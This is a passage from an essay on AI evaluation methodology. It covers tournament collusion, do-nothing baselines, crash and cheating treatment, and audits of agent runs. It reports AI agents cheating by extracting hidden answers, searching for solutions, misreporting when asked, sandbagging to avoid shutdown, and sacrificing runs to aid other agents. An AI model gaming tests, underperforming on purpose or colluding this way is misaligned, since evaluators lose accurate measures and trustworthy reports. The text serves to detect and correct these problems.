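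Placement rounds, which assign entrants to divisions of similar strength, have the same flaw, though they serve no safety purpose. A strong entrant that plays badly in the placement round gets weaker opponents and a better chance of a prize. The organizer can pay larger prizes in the higher divisions, or move entrants up as soon as their results are too good for their division.

### Southampton's sacrificed entries

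In all these cases, the entrant that loses also benefits. But when one owner controls several entrants, some can lose on purpose to help the others, much as Eurisko's damaged ship sank itself to help its fleet.

A tournament in 2004 showed how effective deliberate losses can be. It marked the twentieth anniversary of a contest in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The original contest's winner was tit-for-tat, a simple strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

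The organizers of the 2004 tournament invited researchers to enter more than one program. There were 223 entries, and each played all the others. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain what their group at the University of Southampton did. They entered four teams of 28 programs, or 112 in all, just over half of the field. (Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gave the number as 60 in a report for Wired.)

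The programs could communicate only through the game, so they opened each match with an agreed sequence of moves, which Grossman reported was five to ten moves long. Programs that recognized each other as teammates cooperated, except when one was the team's leader. In that case the ordinary member kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none. Ordinary members always defected against programs outside the team to hold down those programs' scores.

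Leaving aside the opening signal, a leader collected 1,000 points from each sacrificed member in a 200-round match. A rival that met the same member and defected in return collected about 200. Each sacrificed entry could put the leader 800 points further ahead of that rival, so the 27 other members of a team could together add 21,600 points to the leader's advantage.

Southampton's programs took the first three places in the league with standard rules, scoring 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511, according to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. GRIM, a stock strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects, came fourth with 100,611. Many of Southampton's other programs finished at the bottom. They also distorted the order of the remaining entrants, because GRIM does well when half the players always defect. Slany and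 Kienreich's own program occasionally tried to restore cooperation, which lost it points, and it finished 7 points behind GRIM.

The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quoted a team member as saying that the solution beat tit-for-tat. *Tit for Tat*, a commentary from CITP at Princeton, disagreed, arguing that the average Southampton program had apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, so the sacrifices made sense only because the tournament rewarded the single best entry. The commentary relied on press accounts, but it identifies the rule that made losing worthwhile. Ranking owners by the average score of their entries would have removed much of the benefit.

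It might not have been enough in the tournament's other league, where random errors changed some moves. Errors make it hard for honest strategies to keep cooperating, because each mistake can set off a round of retaliation. Teammates that have recognized each other can ignore these mistakes. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations, where one move in ten went wrong, a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round, while the best of 18 rival strategies averaged 2.22. The team's members gained more by cooperating with each other than they lost to their leader.

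The errors could also corrupt the recognition signal. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, a 15-move signal gets through intact only 21% of the time. For the 2005 tournament, the team chose its signals from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send data over unreliable connections. The code can correct up to three wrong moves in 15, so the signal can be recovered 94% of the time.

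### Limits on entries

The obvious remedy is to limit how many programs an owner can enter, but the limit has to be very low. Rogers and colleagues tested small teams against the 18 rival strategies. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, which was a mediocre strategy in this field. The table shows how often a team member won the tournament.

| Team size | No errors | One move in ten goes wrong | Same, with the lowest total scorer removed after each tournament |
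|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost never | 48% | 77% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 100% |

The last column shows a countermeasure that other researchers had proposed. It repeats the tournament and each time eliminates the player with the lowest score so far, which should remove sacrificed players first. This had worked moderately well without errors, but with errors the sacrificed players ranked near the top, so the format eliminated honest players instead and made the team stronger.

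The organizers of the 2005 tournament limited each institution to 20 entries. More researchers entered teams that year, and teams took three of the top four places in the league without errors. Slany and Kienreich won that league with a program called the Godfather and 20 helpers called Hitmen. Southampton won the league with errors, 5% ahead of its closest competitor.

A separate league allowed one program per team. This stops teams from openly entering several programs that help each other, but it also prevents researchers from comparing several versions of an idea, and an owner can get around the limit with false names. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered two colluding programs under the invented name Constantin Ionescu, and the organizers apparently didn't notice. DARPA planned for such sock-puppet teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier by limiting how much their help could be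 worth, which is more dependable than trying to identify every owner.

Detecting collusion from the moves is unreliable. Slany and Kienreich finished second in the one-program league and suspected the winner of collusion because some of the lowest-ranked programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. They then found that the same programs did this with their own entry. Both leading strategies tried to recover from mistakes, and the moves they used for this happened to make a few weak opponents keep cooperating. Slany and Kienreich concluded that there had most likely been no collusion. They also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

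An organizer who wants to allow several entries per owner can change which matches count. Excluding matches between teammates would have removed the 1,000-point wins of Southampton's leaders, but their teammates would still have lowered rivals' scores. Each owner could instead name one entry in advance, and only matches between named entries would count toward the ranking. The other matches would still provide research data, but the organizer would have to run many that don't affect the result.

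### Isolated runs

Agents can also help each other when they work on separate tasks and were not meant to interact. In August 2026, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that some OpenAI agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A per-task score records such a run as a failure, even if it later helps many other runs.

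This kind of sacrifice is useful only if the information reaches someone. Evaluators can give each run its own storage, credentials and network, delete everything when the run ends, and check that no shared service lets one run leave data for another. They also need to keep grading feedback from reaching runs that are still in progress.

Isolation makes an evaluation slower and more expensive because every run needs its own copy of software that the runs could otherwise share. It also rules out tasks that require the live internet or cooperation between agents. If cooperation is part of the task, the evaluator can score the group as a whole, so that one agent's deliberate loss and the gain it gives a partner count toward the same total. The group score is then a poor measure of what any one agent can do.

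Isolation can't completely block communication between entrants that play each other, because each player has to see the other's moves, and Southampton's programs communicated through their moves alone.

### Fixed opponents

If entrants never play each other, none of them can lose to help another. The organizer can supply a set of opponents, have every entrant play all of them under the same conditions, and rank the entrants by average score. This format has no groups or spare places, so an entrant also can't gain by changing its path through the tournament. A better result against any opponent raises the entrant's average and doesn't affect anyone else's.

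Developers can prepare for a known set of opponents, which weakens this design. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against a collection of more than 170 opponents, and all the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. Facing so many opponents is a demanding test, but the result doesn't show how the strategies would do against players outside the collection. In Pommerman, for example, Skynet's win rate fell sharply after a single change to its usual opponent.

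Organizers can publish some opponents for practice and keep others hidden for the ranking. They need to replace the hidden opponents from time to time, because developers learn something about them from each round of published scores. Scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable unless the organizer reruns the older entrants against the new opponents.

A fixed set of opponents also can't show how an agent responds to rivals that study it and adapt. An organizer who wants to test that can rank entrants by their scores against the fixed set and hold a separate open tournament as an exhibition. Entrants could still lose on purpose in the exhibition, but those losses wouldn't change their rank.

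## Correcting capability estimates that self-sabotage has distorted

A better scoring rule helps only with future runs. An evaluator who already has scores from a rule that rewarded self-sabotage has to estimate ability from them, and those scores can overstate or understate it.

An agent that switches off its service keeps its flags and looks secure, even if it knows little about defense. But an agent looks less able than it is when it gives up on a penalized task. For example, the language model that lost points for every token would record no successes on a problem it could have solved 30% of the time.

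*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects documented causes of inaccurate scores. Scores were too high when agents looked up answers or altered the grading code, and too low when tools didn't work, graders were too strict or models refused to take part.

### Claude against Claude

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending in 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the scoring problems don't depend on the model.

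In each 15-minute match, the two teams received identical copies of a vulnerable Linux machine. One agent on each team attacked the rival's copy, knowing only its network address. At the same time, a second agent had full control of the team's own copy and had to defend it.

As in CAIBench, a team gained 100 points for capturing the rival's user flag and 200 for its root flag, and the victim lost no points. A team could also earn up to 200 points for availability, in two installments of up to 100, each based on all the checks up to that point. The maximum was therefore 500, and the team with the higher total won.

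The instructions banned destructive acts. Attackers could not flood the rival's machine with traffic, destroy system files or use brute force to guess passwords. Defenders had the same restrictions as in CAIBench. They also could not change passwords and had to back up any file before changing it. The instructions warned them about the availability checks.

The agents also had human help. Attackers had trouble using a common networking tool to open a remote command line, so the researchers steered them toward other methods. The researchers also stepped in when defenders got lost in settings unrelated to a vulnerability. The agents didn't always follow the advice.

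Each match counts as two deployments, one for each team.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 deployments |
|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender patched one and kept full availability | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 15.2% |
| Attacker gained initial access to the rival's machine | 28.3% |

Defenders succeeded significantly more often than attackers by the first measure, but the difference was not significant by either of the stricter measures. The answer to the researchers' question therefore depends on whether a patch that harms the service counts as a success.

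### Scores below the do-nothing baseline

An idle team would presumably have kept its services up and scored 200. Of the 46 deployments, 24 scored exactly 200, 17 scored less and 5 scored more, for an average of 177. In 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner, the teams had equal points from flags, so availability alone decided the winner.

In match 18879, one team found and patched a vulnerability but lost 29 availability points. The other team found and patched nothing, kept all 200 points and won. Neither attacker got in. In match 18867, one team patched its machine and captured a user flag but lost 100 availability points. It drew with a team that had patched nothing and captured no flags.

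An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would also have preferred the defenders that didn't patch. Of the 21 deployments without a patch, 11 (52%) finished with full availability and no intruder, compared with 7 of the 25 with a patch (28%). That doesn't mean patching made the machines less safe, because weaknesses that are hard to find keep the defender from patching as well as the attacker from getting in.

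Most of the damage was accidental. Balassone and colleagues report that defenders often lost availability by changing the settings for remote login or other services that weren't vulnerable. This lowered their scores, so it wasn't self-sabotage.

The scoring rule also gave teams little reason to shut a service down on purpose. If the two installments came halfway through the match and at the end, a team that went offline for the second half lost 50 points. Attackers gained an average of only 17 points from flags in a whole match. A shutdown would have helped only a team that had good reason to expect a theft.

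Some of the machines may have been faulty. On two, Earl and Anglicus, neither team patched anything, yet all four copies lost availability and one scored zero. On Illogical, which came up twice, all four defenders patched something and lost at least half of their availability points. The researchers did not run an untouched copy of each machine, which would have helped to separate bad patches from unreliable services, so the do-nothing score of 200 is an assumption. A real idle team would also have been an easy target, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge, so it might have lost more matches.

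### Measuring from the do-nothing score

Scores like these are easier to interpret when zero means no better than doing nothing. The adjusted score is

(score − do-nothing score) / (maximum − do-nothing score).

The adjusted score is the entrant's score minus the idle score, divided by the maximum score minus the idle score. An idle entrant gets 0%, a perfect one gets 100%, and one that would have done better by staying idle gets a negative result. In the 23 matches, the average score of 177 is 35% of the maximum of 500. With an idle score of 200, the adjusted average is (177 − 200)/(500 − 200), or about −8%.

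The next table does the same for the Cyber Grand Challenge final, using a maximum of 568,800 and the higher of the two do-nothing estimates.

| Entrant | Points | Share of maximum | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 47% | 3.7% |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 46% | 1.1% |
| *Does nothing* | *258,500* | *45%* | *0%* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 45% | −1.3% |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 44% | −2.2% |
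| Galactica | 247,534 | 44% | −3.5% |
| Jima | 246,437 | 43% | −3.9% |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 42% | −7.2% |

The finalists stay in the same order because they all have the same baseline and maximum. But the winner, with almost half of the available points, covered less than 4% of the distance from doing nothing to a perfect score. Mechanical Phish, in third place, scores slightly below zero, but +0.2% if the do-nothing score is estimated at about 253,950 to allow for noisy availability checks.

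The maximum is unrealistic. To reach it, an entrant would have had to break into all six rivals' copies of every service in every round and never take its own services down for a patch. Most of the services were never successfully attacked, and two entrants could not both reach the maximum in the same contest, because each would have to break into the other's services.

A lower ceiling gives credit for attacks only in the 259 combinations of service and round in which somebody's attack succeeded. A flawless defender that also made all of those attacks, against every rival, would have scored

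1,422 × 200 + 259 × 200 = 336,200.

Against this ceiling, Mayhem's adjusted score is about 15%. The ceiling depends on how well this group of entrants did, so it isn't a fixed standard either. Choosing a different ceiling changes the size of an adjusted score but never its sign, so the sign is more dependable than the size.

The adjustment is most useful for comparing tests with different baselines. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. It passes these because the right response is sometimes to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and on those tasks the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. The adjustment turns a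 score of 50% into 19% on the airline tasks and 47% on the shop tasks.

The airline tasks also made agents look worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from 13 agents and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy. On average, an agent would solve a task on all five attempts 20.8% of the time on the full set and 40.0% of the time without the faulty tasks.

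An idle agent does the same thing on every attempt, so its 38% applies to this stricter measure too. If the two studies used the same version of the tasks, the average agent scored well below the idle one. Nobody can adjust the 40.0% in the same way until someone runs an idle agent on the corrected tasks.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark of tasks that people might delegate to an agent, reports the score of a do-nothing agent. This agent sends one fixed, uninformative reply, uses no tools, and passes 0 of 397 tasks, so the benchmark's scores need no adjustment for this baseline.

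### Crashes and ratings

Contests between agents often publish Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts results into points. If an agent wins a share s of its games against an opponent and there are no draws, its rating is higher than the opponent's by

400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

Two equally capable agents each win half their games against each other, so their rating gap is zero. If one of them crashes in 20% of the games and each crash counts as a loss, it wins half of the other 80%, or 40% in total. The rating formula then puts it about 70 points below the other agent.

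The effect of crashes on a rating depends on the agent's strength, so adding 70 points to every agent that crashes this often would be wrong. If crashes cut an agent's win rate from 90% to 72%, its rating falls by about 218 points. The same crash rate cuts a weaker agent's win rate from 10% to 8%, which lowers its rating by about 43 points.

The evaluator could leave the crashed games out instead. This works if the crashes are random, but an agent may crash only when it is about to lose. In that case, our agent wins 50 of the remaining 80 games, and its rating is about 89 points too high.

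| Treatment of crashed games | Crashes at random | Crashes only in lost positions |
|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 70 points too low | correct |
| Leave out | correct | 89 points too high |

"Correct" here means correct about playing strength. A company that plans to use the agent may want every crash to count, since it will have to deal with them.

The choice of how to count runs can matter far more than this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR faced the same decision about how to count these runs, though they weren't self-sabotage.

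| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise.

### Telling calculation from failure

An evaluator needs to know why a run ended badly to decide how to treat it. The agent may have tried and failed, or it may have responded to the scoring rule, either by reasoning about it or through a habit that scored well in training.

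*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling logs from runs that hit errors, came close to a limit on messages or steps, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. To find self-sabotage, an evaluator should also include early failures and every run in which the agent's own service went down. A command to stop the service, with no later attempt to restart it, suggests a deliberate shutdown, while a restart just after a change to a settings file suggests a repair.

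In one of the 23 matches, a defender found a service running a script in debugging mode, which would have let an intruder run commands. The defender copied the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. An availability check during the restart might have recorded an outage.

Timing can also help distinguish calculated shutdowns from botched patches. Under CAIBench's rules, a shutdown that protects only a user flag can't improve an agent's margin when more than five rounds remain. Calculated shutdowns of this kind should therefore come near the end of a match, while botched patches can happen at any time.

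The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited in runs where they had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models didn't consistently admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. So an agent may be responding to the points table even if it never mentions points.

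The evaluator can change the payoff for quitting and rerun the same tasks. In the maze, this means raising only the penalty for jumping into the pit. If the agent then jumps in less often, it was responding to the penalty. If it jumps in just as often, it may simply be bad at finding the goal.

The agent may also be quitting out of habit. The Road Runner agents kept dying even when the penalty was too large for a death to benefit them. An agent that learned to quit in training may need more training under the new rule before its behavior changes.

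The comparison also needs enough runs. If an agent quits in 6 of 20 runs under the old rule and 2 of 20 under the new one, chance could easily explain the difference. If the rates are the same over 50 runs each (15 and 5), chance is a much less likely explanation.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did something similar by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents implying that it rewards honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

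The experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so its behavior depended much less on what it thought would score well.

Højmark and colleagues chose not to state the grader's preference in the instructions because a model might not believe an odd rule, or might recognize the test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. An evaluator who edits a points table takes the same risks, so the new rule should look as ordinary as the old one.

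Rescoring old runs takes the least compute of these checks, because nobody has to run the agents again. The evaluator applies several scoring rules to the same logs and looks for conclusions that change.

Both teams in the 23 matches used the same model and the same instructions, yet Team 2 won 9 of the 11 matches that had a winner. If only flags count, Team 1 wins two matches, Team 2 wins none, and the other 21 are draws. Neither result is good evidence that one team was better. Two equal teams would produce a split at least as uneven as 9–2 about 7% of the time.

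An evaluator can't learn from rescoring what the agents would have done under another rule. An agent that shut down its service might have kept defending it if that had scored better. If the conclusion depends on which scoring rule is used, the evaluator needs new runs.

### Checking for sandbagging

Changing the points for quitting may have no effect on a sandbagging agent. An evaluator would instead have to change the consequences of the score, such as a restriction on agents that do well.

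The order of the scores may also help reveal self-sabotage. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores. In the paper's simulations, an agent would be shut down or retrained if its total score reached a threshold. When the threshold was lenient, the agent scored highly for the first 5 to 10 of 50 tasks and then held back to stay below it. A merely weak agent has no reason to produce this pattern, but real models may not produce it so clearly.

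On multiple-choice tests, a score far below chance suggests that the agent knows the answers and is avoiding them. With four options per question, a guesser gets about 25 of 100 right and scores 12 or lower only about once in a thousand tests. However, when told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) favored answers in certain positions rather than avoiding the right ones, so a score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

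*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found in a blind test that transcripts did not reliably distinguish sandbagging from inability. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Improvement after this training is therefore weak proof that a model was sandbagging, though the training is still useful for finding out what the model can do.

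### An audit of 1,518 runs

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode audited a much larger set of runs, 1,518 in total. They tested 22 language models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a collection of past CTF problems. Each model tried every puzzle under three sets of instructions.

The audit concerns cheating in general, mostly by searching the web for published solutions, so it gives no estimate of how common self-sabotage is. But its procedure would work for both:

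1. A language model read each transcript and labeled it clean or cheated, with evidence.
2. A program searched every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms, because the language model tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.
3. Where the two disagreed, the language model looked at the action again in context.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked a sample of the other verdicts.

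An evaluator could adapt this to self-sabotage by having the program search for commands that stop services, delete files or end the run. Context matters here too, since a legitimate repair may include the same commands.

The language model also checked whether each run had been a fair attempt. If at least the first five tool calls failed with the same error, the evaluation was at fault. If the agent ran out of time after working on the puzzle, the attempt was fair.

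In the 506 runs with no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles, only 2 of them without cheating.

The lower figure underestimates what the models could do. When the instructions told them to solve the puzzles legitimately, the rate of clean solutions rose to 36.0%, or 34.4% with a longer warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean solutions to 20 with the shorter instruction, so it could evidently solve many of the puzzles on which it had cheated. Removing suspect passes is therefore only a first correction. An evaluator gets a better estimate by rerunning the agent under a rule that gives it a reason to make an honest attempt.

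Grok 4.20 did quit under the shorter instruction, ending 18 of its 23 runs within six messages and using no tools in 13 runs. The team excluded all 23 because it judged that they contained no valid attempts. Counting them as failures would have lowered the clean-solution rate from 36.0% to 34.4%, the same as with the longer warning. Both instructions led to 174 clean solutions, so the difference in rates comes entirely from the exclusion.

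Each model tried each puzzle only once under each set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about 4 puzzles out of 23. They took their language-model judge's accuracy from an earlier study and didn't measure it separately before the audit. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing such a judge's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to write the labeling rules.

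### What to publish with the scores

A reader can't correct a score without knowing how the runs ended and what the rule paid for each ending. A report on an affected evaluation should include:

- the full scoring rule, with the points for quitting, crashing, going offline and running out of time
- the do-nothing score, measured under the same conditions, and the maximum
- the number of runs that ended in each way, and the evidence for calling any of them deliberate
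- the result under each reasonable treatment of those runs, as METR provided
- the number of repeated runs and how much the results varied
- any human help, listed by run

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends labeling each failure by whether it came from the task, the recorded evidence, the evaluator or the agent. It also recommends releasing the agent's actions, tool outputs, timestamps and changes in system state. With these, others can rescore the runs under a rule the original evaluator didn't consider.

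Publishing full logs can spoil a test, because the logs contain solutions that later agents may find. In the Dreadnode audit, 96% of the cheating runs without a warning involved a web search. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. An evaluator can also release the complete logs once the tasks are no longer in use.

For the 23 Claude matches, a short summary might look like this:

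| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 177 of 500 |
| Do-nothing score | 200, assumed, not measured |
| Adjusted average | −8% |
| Deployments that lost availability after a patch | 14 of 25 |
| Deployments that lost availability without a patch | 7 of 21 |
| Causes of the losses | described, but not counted |
| Human help | described, but not listed by match |

A reader would need the last two rows to work out how many of the 21 losses came from the agents and how many from the machines.
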